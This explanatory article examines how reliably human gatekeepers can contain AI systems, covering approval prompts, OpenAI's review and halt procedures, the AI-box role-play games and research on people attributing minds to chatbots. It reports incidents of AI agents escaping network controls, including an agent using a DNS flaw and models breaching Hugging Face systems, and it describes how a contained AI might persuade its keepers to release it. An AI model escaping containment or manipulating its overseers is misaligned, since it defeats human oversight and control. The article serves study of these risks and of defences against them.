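# Human Susceptibility to Persuasion by AI and the Reliability of Human Gatekeepers

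## Why containing an AI comes down to human decisions

Human susceptibility to persuasion by AI is how readily people change what they believe or do after contact with an AI system. Researchers study it in connection with elections, advertising, fraud and the wellbeing of people who talk to chatbots. It also matters for AI safety because plans for keeping a powerful AI system under control usually include a person who can say yes or no at some point. Legislators have begun to require such a person by law. If the system's output can change that person's answer for the wrong reasons, the plan is weaker than it appears.

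Containment means limiting what an AI system can reach or do, whether or not the system is trustworthy. The usual tool is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with few ways in or out. Alignment, by contrast, is the effort to make a system behave as its developers intend. Developers want containment for when alignment has failed, or when nobody can tell yet whether it has worked.

A perfectly contained AI, on a sealed computer that lets nothing out, is useless because it can't fix a bug or suggest a drug. Any useful container therefore has an opening, and somebody has to decide what goes through it. A gate is a point where an AI's action, output or release goes ahead only if a person allows it, and that person is the gatekeeper. Automatic filters do much of the sorting, but people write their rules and handle the cases they flag.

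### Five gates in present use

The most familiar gate is the approval prompt. AI agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, some of which involve sensitive steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's common pattern, in which the software blocks disallowed actions and asks the user to explicitly approve sensitive ones. This works less well when an agent runs for days, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something the user would never have approved. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that follows the entire run and can pause it so that the user can review it and decide whether the agent continues. The gatekeeper is still a user in the middle of their own work, who probably wants the task finished.

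Code review is an older human check, in which programmers read one another's changes before merging them into shared software. A human can review an agent's changes in the same way. The reviewer typically sees the change, some test results and a written explanation, all of which the agent may have produced.

People also act as a less obvious kind of gate during training. Developers show them several answers from a model and ask which is better, then train the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. These choices don't let anything out of the sandbox, but they influence the next version of the model, and a mistake that many judges make in the same direction becomes part of how that version behaves.

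People also decide whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI chose not to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

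Finally, somebody can order a running system to halt. A running job normally continues until a person stops it, whereas a model stays unreleased until a person approves it. An absent or hesitant gatekeeper therefore only delays a release, but could allow a lot of harm by failing to halt a running system.

### OpenAI's reviews and halt orders

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) is a current example of how these gates fit together. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a summary in the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board committee supervises.

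During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, on the grounds that nobody can yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. Training runs without an internet connection, behind three barriers: a sandbox that restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary that cuts off the whole cluster. Once the model is deployed internally, employees use it for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. The people who review the model between those stages therefore decide when to remove the strongest technical limits, after which OpenAI relies more on alignment, automatic safeguards and monitoring.

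In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI describes this as an aspiration. Whoever signs off on a safety case is a gatekeeper whose entire job is to judge whether an argument is sound.

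Halting a model starts with detection. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a series of automated layers, from probes of the model's internal activity to AI agents that investigate suspicious behaviour, followed by a human response. If the responders decide to intervene, they can use the system described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. It connects every research job that runs a model, stops the model's output within 35 seconds of the decision, and also stops the output if the system itself goes down.

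Those 35 seconds begin once somebody has decided, and an incident on September 20, 2026 suggests how long the rest can take. An agent in training used a flaw in the network's name-lookup settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's account, reported by 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only two and a half hours later. OpenAI had adopted a rule the month before that a flagged process halts unless staff confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. If the rule covered this job, it did not work as intended. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) lists an alert that failed to trigger the expected stop among the company's reasons for revising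 its procedures.

In none of these accounts did an agent persuade anyone not to stop it. The delay looks like an ordinary failure of procedure, and a safeguard can fail that way without any persuasion. OpenAI has since automated one such decision. When monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet, the work stops while the system pages the security staff.

### The older argument that the person is the weak part

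People worried about gatekeepers long before these arrangements existed. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Vinge thought that over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice for the keepers that also happened to lead to freedom.

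Philosophers later developed the point. David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) starts from I. J. Good's idea that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity could also design still better machines. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the "oracle", a confined AI that only answers questions. Their paper, *Thinking Inside the Box*, covers both human and technical dangers. According to the Alignment Forum's summary in *Oracle AI*, the human dangers include psychological vulnerabilities that an oracle could exploit through social engineering (deceiving or pressuring people into doing things, without having to break a technical defence). Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats containment as a supplement to giving a system safe goals rather than a substitute for it.

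These authors differ in detail, but the shared argument runs roughly like this:

1. A contained AI is useful only if some of its output reaches the world outside.
2. A person decides which output gets through, or what to do about it.
3. That decision depends partly on what the AI has produced.
4. An AI much more capable than the person could find output that leads the person to allow something that ought to stay inside.
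5. An AI whose goals conflict with those of its keepers would have a reason to produce such output.

If an AI is capable of persuading its gatekeeper and has goals that being released would serve, containment works only as long as the gatekeeper refuses to release it. The people responsible for such an AI should therefore not rely on containment alone.

The premise about usefulness is close to true by definition, but a company can change whether a person makes the gatekeeping decisions and how much of the AI's output that person sees. Bostrom suggested, for example, building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only when all of them agree.

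The argument depends mostly on the empirical claim that a capable enough AI could find the right output. Part of that claim concerns future machines, which nobody can test yet. The other part concerns how far people's decisions shift after contact with an AI, and under what conditions. Researchers can measure that now with existing systems, and they have been trying since the AI-box game, in which one person played the AI and another the gatekeeper. However, the large experiments recruit ordinary members of the public, so applying their results to a trained overseer, who expects trouble and has colleagues to consult, requires a further inference.

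Whether an AI has conflicting goals is also an empirical question, but it is about the AI rather than people. It matters less than the argument implies, because a gatekeeper can approve a harmful change without reading it even when the system that proposed it has no hostile goal.

Technical controls can also fail. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, they went through an internal service for fetching software packages and didn't need anyone to let them out. Still, imperfect confinement is better than none. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) accepted that people remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering, or may grow dependent on an oracle, a confined AI that answers questions,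 but still judged it strictly safer than an unconfined AI.

### Four ways to approve the wrong change

A human gatekeeper can fail in several quite different ways. Suppose an engineer reviews a change that an AI agent has written for a hospital's appointment software. The change speeds up a slow search, but it also widens the agent's own access to patient records, which the hospital forbids without a separate sign-off. She approves the change. Her approval alone doesn't show why she failed to stop it.

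Perhaps she sees a mind in the agent. Mind attribution means crediting a system with mental states, whether or not it has them. People may credit a system with experience (the capacity to feel) or intelligence (the capacity to reason and plan). The best-known psychological account of how people perceive minds also has two dimensions, experience and agency (the capacity to plan and act), and agency overlaps heavily with intelligence in this sense. After weeks of working with the agent, she may feel that refusing a request would hurt it, or assume that such a thoughtful colleague must have had a reason for asking. Seeing a mind in the agent becomes a failure only when it changes her decision.

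She may defer to the agent, which means accepting its answer or request without adequately checking it herself. The agent's last sixty changes were fine, the tests pass, and it is ten to six, so she never opens the file that contains the access rule. If the hospital's security scanner had shown a warning on the same screen and she had still followed the agent's summary, psychologists would call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid even when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

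The agent may also persuade the gatekeeper. She notices the access rule, asks about it, and is convinced by the explanation that the faster search needs it. If the explanation is false, the safeguard has failed. If it is true, she has learned something about the software and should now ask for the separate sign-off. Gatekeepers need to be open to explanations, because one who could never be persuaded would also be useless.

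Or she takes the agent's side. She reads the code correctly, knows the rule, and knows that the search would work without the extra access. She approves the access anyway because she thinks the agent ought to have it.

In practice these overlap, since someone who sees the agent as a colleague will probably check its work less closely. They are still worth separating because the remedies differ. A checklist and an extra half hour would help the engineer who skipped the file, but would do very little for the one who read it and wanted the agent to have the records. The hospital's log shows the same click in every case, which is one reason researchers run experiments instead of relying on logs.

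### Persuasion, manipulation and how researchers measure them

Persuasion is any communication that changes what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or misleading a person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction between rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons and succeeds only if they survive the listener's scrutiny, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is a form of manipulation. Companies treat manipulation as a safety issue. OpenAI (2026), for example, lists both harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risk areas in its Frontier Governance Framework.

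Manipulation differs from honest persuasion in how it changes a person's mind, so the change alone doesn't show which one occurred. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" and count manipulative cues separately. Honest persuasion and manipulation both matter for a human gatekeeper, because an honest but mistaken argument can get a bad change approved just as well as a dishonest one.

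Their nine studies, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, also show how such measurement works. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with an AI model for at least five exchanges, while others turned over information cards. Everyone gave a final rating and made choices with real consequences, including one about money.

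The people with the cards are the control group, who go through the same study without meeting the persuader. Researchers need a control group because people's answers change even without a persuader, for instance because they have had time to think. The persuasive effect is the difference in final attitude or behaviour between those who met the persuader and the control group. The cards in these studies also favoured one side, so the effect is what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. The same conversations would probably have shown a larger effect if the control group had read nothing.

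For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers usually report the effect in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If 30% of a control group sign a petition and 42% of the people who talked to the AI do, the effect is 12 percentage points. A newspaper might correctly call that a 40% increase, but the same phrase would describe a rise from 1% to 1.4%, which is only 0.4 percentage points.

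Studies use different rating scales, such as 100 points or seven, so their results are easier to compare in standard deviations. The standard deviation describes how widely people's scores spread around the average. When the scores form a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of it. If the standard deviation on a 100-point scale is 25, an average shift of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the control group to about its 58th percentile. Because each study tests only a sample of people, researchers usually add a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated studies, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true effect. An estimated effect of 12 points is much less precise with an interval from 3 to 21 than with one from 11 to 13.

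## Role-played tests of whether a gatekeeper can be talked round

The AI-box game is the oldest attempt to test whether a capable AI could persuade the person guarding it to let it out. Two people talk by text. One plays an AI confined to a computer, and the other plays a gatekeeper who can release it. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to release the AI before time runs out; otherwise the gatekeeper wins. Because a person plays the AI, the game shows what one person can persuade another to do, and applying the result to AI requires further argument.

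Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, first played the AI-box game in March 2002. People kept telling him that they would keep an advanced AI sealed up until it had convinced them it was safe. He answered that it would convince them whether it was safe or not, and they said they couldn't imagine anything that would change their minds. Yudkowsky (2002) wrote in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that the game was meant to show that these people were wrong. Much of the later dispute about the game comes from readers who took it to prove something broader.

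### The rules

Yudkowsky wrote the rules down after the second game and posted them to a mailing list on July 6, 2002, in *AI-Box Experiments*. For the first two games, the players had agreed only on secrecy and a minimum of two hours, though he says he followed the later rules for the AI player.

The AI player may lie, but can't offer or threaten anything outside the fiction. The only real money is a sum fixed in advance, which the AI player pays if the gatekeeper holds out. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time but may resist in any way, including by flatly refusing or dropping out of character. The gatekeeper also settles disputes about the rules and announces any release. Neither player reveals the conversation unless both consent.

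The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases the AI. Accepting a blueprint or opening a network connection doesn't count, even if a real AI could obviously use it to escape. The game therefore leaves out most of the ways the engineer with the hospital software could fail, such as approving a change that happens to free the agent.

Some of the rules also remove help that a real gatekeeper would normally have. The gatekeeper must decide alone, without consulting friends or a committee. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can say that the week has passed, and if the gatekeeper tests the AI within the story, the AI player makes up the result. Yudkowsky suggested variants in which several gatekeepers must all agree, but left them for others to try.

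### Three releases in five games

Nathan Russell, the first gatekeeper, played for $10, and David McFadzean, the second, played for $20 in July 2002. Both released the AI. At the time, Yudkowsky would play only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them.

Yudkowsky played three more games after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could get them to let him out. In his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he recalls that these challengers seemed curious rather than sincerely convinced, and that he checked they could afford to lose the money. He won the first game and lost the other two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

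So three gatekeepers in five released the AI, or 60%. The simplest textbook confidence interval for that rate runs from 17% to 103%, which is a sign that the formula doesn't suit so small a sample. The Wilson interval works better. It contains every true release rate *p* for which an observed 60% would lie within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical gap between the rate in a sample and the true rate. The limits are the two solutions of

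|0.6 − *p*| = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/5)

which are about 0.23 and 0.88. The games are therefore compatible with a true rate below one in four and with one close to nine in ten.

The order of the results could be due to chance. Both cheap games, which came first, ended in release, and two of the three expensive ones didn't. If three releases fell at random among five games, the first two games would both end in release 30% of the time.

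Even the wide interval accounts only for chance, and it treats the games as independent draws from one population of gatekeepers. But Yudkowsky played the AI every time and presumably got better at it, the gatekeepers volunteered, the stakes rose, and he chose when to stop. The 60% is at most an estimate of how often Yudkowsky would win against the sort of person who would challenge him.

### Later players

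The largest series is also the most poorly reported. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an entry on LessWrong, the online forum that became the game's main home, says that Justin Corwin played the AI 26 times, with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. The series could have been the most informative, because these gatekeepers hadn't come forward to prove a point. But the entry gives no count of his wins, saying only that he won many games and did not win others.

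The best-documented player after Yudkowsky is the pseudonymous Tuxedage, who lost a game as the AI in January 2013. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports a later win as the AI and another as the gatekeeper. Tuxedage played the AI in two more games that September, and the gatekeeper refused to release it both times, once after two and a half hours and once after five. In a further game, the gatekeeper released the AI. Tuxedage gives a record of three wins and three losses, which seems to include the win as gatekeeper.

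In 2015 a player called pinkgothic, in the role of the AI, won release from a gatekeeper who had put the chance of that at 0%. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) includes the logs, published with the gatekeeper's consent. Part of the logs was missing, and the two players reconstructed it from memory. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, published in early 2024, describes how Datawitch, a software engineer, released a housemate, Ra, after about four hours. Datawitch had at first thought the game not worth playing because losing seemed impossible.

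| AI player | Games | Releases | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Yudkowsky, later games | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Tuxedage, from 2013 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Fjoelsvider, against Tuxedage, 2013 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| pinkgothic, 2015 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ra, against Datawitch, about 2024 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 6 |

Seven releases in thirteen games almost certainly overstates how often the AI player wins, though people do sometimes say it is about half the time. A release usually makes a better story than a refusal, so players are more likely to report it. Under Datawitch's post, at least two people mentioned in passing that they had once won as gatekeeper, one of them easily, and one wondered whether anybody bothers to report such games. If one game in five ended in release, and players wrote up every release but only one refusal in four, readers would hear of twenty releases and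 twenty refusals from a hundred games. In 2013 Tuxedage, who knew the scene well, said that AI wins were definitely the exception.

The write-ups do record well how badly the players predicted their own games. Before the two September refusals, one gatekeeper, Alexei, gave Tuxedage, who played the AI, a 2% chance of winning, and the other gave less than 1%. Both held out, but both said afterwards that they had come close to giving in. Alexei concluded that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate how persuadable you are. Tuxedage's own estimates of the chances of winning, 90% and 85%, were no better.

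### What the secrecy hides

Only the participants have seen what happened in Yudkowsky's five games. Two days after posting the rules, Yudkowsky explained that he didn't want people to read a transcript and decide that they would never have fallen for it. When pinkgothic published a win, one of the first commenters reacted this way, writing that he would never have done what the gatekeeper did, although he found the game a convincing picture of what would happen with other people.

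But secrecy can also hide a weak result. A commenter on Datawitch's post pointed out that the gatekeeper in a reported release might only have agreed to announce one, perhaps for a bribe or because a story about an escaping AI would make the public take the risk more seriously. The second motive is a concern because many of the players already believed in that risk and wanted others to. The commenter suggested that a trusted third party could read the log and answer a few questions about it. Other members of the forum have done something similar, reading the logs of Tuxedage's first win and of the anonymous September game and confirming that the players had kept to the rules.

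Fraud is therefore a poor explanation for the whole record. The more serious problem is that without a transcript, nobody can tell whether a gatekeeper gave in for a reason that would apply in a real control room or for one that exists only in a game. Datawitch fairly replied that the conversation contained personal things and would have gone differently in public, but the evidence is still missing.

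### Whether a real gatekeeper would be harder to persuade

Datawitch knew that a housemate was playing the AI and that typing the release phrase would do no harm. Several commenters thought this made the game worthless, because someone who believed that a release might kill people would surely try harder to resist. The money at stake in the first two games was trivial, and Datawitch's game involved none.

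Yudkowsky's third game is some evidence against this, because that gatekeeper gave in with thousands of dollars apparently at stake, though money is a poor substitute for danger. The discussion *AI box role plays* gives a better reply, which is that the pretence removes reasons to release the AI as well as reasons to refuse. A player who wants to win can ignore every benefit the AI offers, because none of them is real. A real gatekeeper works for an organisation that built the system to get something out of it, and might have a sick relative or a deadline that the AI could help with. Whether such reasons outweigh the fear of disaster surely depends on what the gatekeeper is approving. Someone approving a routine software change feels the pressure of deadlines every day and may never think about disaster.

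The rules allow a gatekeeper to just keep typing "no", and Yudkowsky never denied that this would work. Tuxedage thought it defeated the purpose and wrote a stricter version in which gatekeepers must read and consider what the AI player writes, so the later games aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Constant refusal might be a good policy for a real gatekeeper who only has to decide whether to release an AI, but not for one who handles routine requests.

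*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, a 2023 essay, takes the objection about volunteers further. It argues that prison guards rarely release even prisoners much cleverer than themselves. The essay concludes that the people in the games were weak gatekeepers because they had thought a lot about strange AI scenarios and were unusually willing to change their minds when given an argument. It recommends gatekeepers who have a simple morality, or who have been selected or trained to resist new arguments. One reader answered that a prisoner has little to offer and that a guard who opens the door will almost certainly be caught. Another replied that someone who released an AI could also expect trouble, but that in the game the AI player can declare that there won't be any.

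The prison comparison seems right about selection but is less persuasive about AI. Prisons also rely on walls, colleagues and the threat of punishment, so the low rate of releases doesn't measure how well a guard would do alone.

The write-ups suggest that preparation may help. Alexei had a week and a half to study the game, and got a rule changed in the gatekeeper's favour. The anonymous gatekeeper had read Tuxedage's earlier posts and thought there would have been a large chance of giving in otherwise. Both held out, while Datawitch, who hadn't prepared, gave in. Three games are too few to establish that preparation helps, but the results fit what supporters of training would expect.

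### What one release can prove

The tests still support a claim close to the one Yudkowsky set out to test, that people can be wrong when they are sure they would never agree to a release. Some people said that no one could talk them into it, then agreed within a few hours, when all they had to do was refuse. One honest case is enough to support the claim, and the published logs make it hard to believe that there were none. A release by one gatekeeper doesn't prove that another would give in, but it does mean that a person's inability to imagine what would persuade them is weak evidence that nothing would.

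The case for worrying about a much more capable AI then rests on how much weaker the human player is. Ra had about four hours and ordinary human abilities, whereas an AI might have months of shifts and a record of everything the gatekeeper had ever typed to it. If a person can sometimes succeed, a better persuader should succeed more often. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how often an AI would succeed, and it is little help in predicting what would happen if the gatekeeper had colleagues, independent tests and a night to sleep on the decision. The gatekeeper in Tuxedage's first win no longer stood by the release after thinking it over, and described it as something like a phase, so a real delay might have prevented the release.

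Researchers have sometimes drawn stronger conclusions from the games. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) cites Yudkowsky's result as an experiment that others replicated, though Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The paper infers that people shouldn't hold two-way conversations at all with an untrusted system above some level of intelligence. That precaution may be sensible, but the games don't show where that level is. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) more cautiously calls the games informal studies, and notes that developers could carefully screen and train the few people who need to deal directly with such a system.

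By early 2024, some readers thought the question of whether a gatekeeper can be talked round was out of date, because companies were connecting their models to the internet within months of launch. OpenAI now trains its most capable models offline and reviews them before internal use, so people are again deciding what leaves a closed system. Yet there seems to be no published version of the role-played test with a language model as the AI and people as the gatekeepers. Researchers have instead measured how people respond to real models in ordinary conversation, where the models aren't asking to be let out.

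## When people see a mind in a chatbot

People credited chatbots with minds long before chatbots could hold much of a conversation. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, probably the first chatbot. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by finding a keyword in what the user typed and turning the sentence back into a question. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after typing a few lines to it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum later described such reactions as "powerful delusional thinking", as quoted in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026).

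People can treat a computer socially without believing that it has feelings, so "delusion" may be the wrong word for much of what happens when people seem to see a mind in a chatbot. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford ran experiments under the slogan "computers are social actors". In one, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who gave their ratings on the same computer were kinder than those who gave them on a different one, much as people are kinder about a colleague to the colleague's face. The participants were experienced computer users, and they denied that they would ever be polite to a machine. A gatekeeper's politeness towards an agent is therefore weak evidence of what the gatekeeper believes about it.

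### Whether the system has a mind is a separate question

The fact that someone sees a mind in a chatbot doesn't show whether it has one. Comșa (2026) argues in *AI and Consciousness* that nobody can currently settle whether an AI system could be conscious. Researchers have no accepted theory of consciousness even for humans, and existing theories can imply opposite conclusions about the same machine. A model's own answer isn't good evidence either way, because developers train models on human descriptions of experience and then usually train them further in how to talk about themselves. Most experts doubt that current systems are conscious, and many are much less sure about future ones.

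Comșa recommends more research on perceived consciousness, which researchers can measure now. For human gatekeepers, whether an AI seems conscious mostly matters more than whether it is. If the agent in the hospital example did have feelings, the engineer's sympathy would be reasonable, but the patient records would be no safer.

### Measuring two kinds of mind

The split between experience and intelligence comes from asking people about many specific capacities and looking for patterns in the answers. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) did this for ChatGPT by asking US adults to rate, from 1 to 100, how capable it was of each of 20 mental states. Ten were states like planning, memory and reasoning, and ten were states like fear, guilt and pleasure. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds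 groups of ratings that rise and fall together across people. People who rated ChatGPT high on happiness usually rated it high on hope too, but their happiness ratings predicted their memory ratings much less well. Two components, experience and intelligence, accounted for 64% of the variation. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, asked people to rate language models on 40 capacities, which fell into three groups. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.6 for cognitive capacities, 1.8 for emotional ones and 1.1 for physiological ones, such as feeling tired. Intentions, beliefs and free will fell into the emotional group. People who agree that a chatbot can reason may therefore still doubt that it wants anything. This could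 be a problem in a gatekeeper, who would respect the system's judgement without wondering what it was trying to achieve.

Many surveys ask only a single question about consciousness, and the answers mix the two dimensions. Colombatto and colleagues found that people who credited ChatGPT with more experience also rated it as more conscious. People who credited it with more intelligence did too, but the link was weaker.

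### How many people see a mind there

The survey that attracted the most attention was by Colombatto and Fleming (2024), who asked Americans about ChatGPT in July 2023. Two thirds attributed some degree of consciousness to it. Their university, Waterloo, announced the result in *Is AI conscious?*, whose headline answers that most people say yes. TechRadar's *Survey says most believe generative AI is conscious* repeated the claim and gave the sample as 300 people.

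That claim overstates the data. Participants chose a number from 1 (clearly no conscious experience) to 100 (clearly some), and anybody who chose 2 or more counted towards the two thirds. The average was about 26. When Colombatto and colleagues asked the same question in the summer of 2024, 57% of people chose a number above 1, but the median answer was 6. Most of those people were declining to rule out conscious experience, as Comșa does.

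Surveys that ask plainer questions get lower figures. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, found in 2023 that 20% of US adults thought some AI systems were already sentient, and 10% thought ChatGPT was. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked for probabilities instead. In May 2024, the median answer among 825 US adults was a 5% chance that any AI system had subjective experience. Among 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, it was 1%. The averages were higher, at 16% and 12%, because a minority in both groups gave high figures. For the year 2100, the median estimate rose to 60% among the public and 70% among the researchers. Technical people's views on this are evidently not very different from the public's, which matters because technical people are the most likely gatekeepers.

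The broadest survey comes from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which questions people in about 70 countries every two months. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 36.3% of respondents have felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. It also describes this result as one in three people believing that their AI might be conscious. That doesn't follow, because the question combined two things, and a person can feel understood by a chatbot without thinking it is conscious.

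Even when people clearly say that a chatbot is conscious, their answer is hard to interpret. Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that might lie behind the sentence "ChatGPT is conscious". Someone may say it because it seems to be the expected answer, or to show loyalty to an online community. Users of companion apps may be playing along, as people do with fictional characters. Others adopt it as a working assumption because they think it is safer to treat a possibly conscious being as conscious. Some simply believe it, and a few are deluded. Conversely, some users sincerely deny that a chatbot is conscious but still feel guilty after insulting it, and surveys that rely on self-reports will miss them.

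It is also unclear whether attribution is still growing. The Sentience Institute found that US adults saw more of a mind in AI in 2023 than in 2021, before ChatGPT, and Comșa describes the public as increasingly open to the idea. But two comparisons that start in 2023 or later show no rise. The average consciousness rating in the two ChatGPT surveys fell from 25.6 in 2023 to 21.5 in 2024, though Colombatto and colleagues suspect that differences between the samples explain the drop. Chen and colleagues found that ratings of cognitive capacities fell from 5.6 to 5.2 between November 2024 and August 2025, while ratings of emotional capacities hardly changed. Chatbots improved a great deal over those nine months, so perhaps people raised their standards as they got used to them.

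### What makes a chatbot seem more like someone

People rank statements of empathy low when asked what would convince them that an AI was conscious. Agnew, the research director of CIP, reports that 58% would find spontaneous, curious questions convincing, compared with 54% for learning over time and 37% for statements of empathy. But experiments suggest that people are poor judges of what influences them, as the gatekeepers in the AI-box games were.

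Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, had 115 people talk to chatbots. For half of the participants, the researchers varied the chatbots' warmth and competence, each at three levels. For the other half, they varied cognitive empathy (working out how someone feels) and affective empathy (appearing to share the feeling). Each person had 18 interactions, for a total of more than 2,000 across the study, and rated the chatbots on seven-point scales.

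The features that made a chatbot seem like a person were mostly different from those that raised trust in it. Moving from the coldest chatbot to the warmest raised perceived human-likeness by 1.3 points but trust by only 0.6. Moving from the least competent to the most competent raised trust by 2.3 points and had no significant effect on perceived human-likeness. Both kinds of empathy made the chatbot seem somewhat more human, but only cognitive empathy raised trust. Most of the participants were students, the average age was under 21, and the study measured trust by ratings rather than behavior.

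Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, tested 1,530 US adults with a simulated language model. All generations rated it as more human-like when it spoke its answers as well as displaying them. Whether it called itself "I" or "the system" made no consistent difference, so removing the first person from an agent's messages may achieve very little on its own. The youngest adults, aged 18 to 26, rated the system least human-like and trusted it least, which is a little surprising because young people are also the most likely to use AI for company.

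People's impressions also depend on what others tell them about the technology. Chen and colleagues showed 470 people either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video raised the average rating across all 40 capacities from 2.4 to 2.8 on the seven-point scale. The increase remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers were inferring more than the video had told them. The researchers found the same result with 604 new participants nine months later.

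### A month with a friendlier machine

Those experiments were all short, but someone who supervises an AI agent may work with it every day. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial of longer contact, in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

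The researchers controlled the model's manner with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that they added to its internal activity as it ran. Adding the pattern made the model friendlier, more willing to talk about itself and more interested in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five settings and to conversations about either personal matters or UK politics.

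After a month of conversations, the researchers asked participants how conscious AI assistants in general seem during interactions and whether they actually are conscious. They combined answers to the second question with answers to four related ones, such as whether AI can feel emotions or gets upset when insulted. Compared with the relationship-avoiding versions, the relationship-seeking ones raised the "seems conscious" score by 11.0 points out of 100 and the "is conscious" score by 4.9. Most participants still believed that AI is not truly conscious.

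In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. In that group, the friendly versions had no detectable effect on the belief that AI is conscious (0.9 points). Studies that last an hour could easily miss a change like the one in the first trial.

The 11 points are the gap between warm models and deliberately cold ones, so an ordinary chatbot would presumably differ less from a warm one. Steering the model towards friendliness also made it more sycophantic, or more likely to agree with the user, so the trial can't separate the effects of friendliness and sycophancy. But the friendly settings weren't unrealistic. When the researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, the typical 2025 model sat about a quarter of the way from the unsteered setting to the friendliest.

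The trial also included something like Nass's test of manners. When the study was over, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Some of that is habit, since people also said goodbye after a single session, but the odds of doing so were twice as high after a month. The researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the long or the short study, so this comparison provides weaker evidence than the others.

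### Seeing a mind and taking its advice

Colombatto and colleagues tested whether people who see a mind in a chatbot are more likely to follow its suggestions, as we might expect if seeing a mind leads people to trust the chatbot and trust leads them to do what it says.

Their 410 participants, all US adults, answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw a choice presented as ChatGPT's and could change their own. These choices came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control how accurate the advice was. The advice was right 62.5% of the time, and participants' own first answers were right 62.7% of the time. Participants also rated ChatGPT's consciousness and the 20 mental states, half of them before the quiz and half after it.

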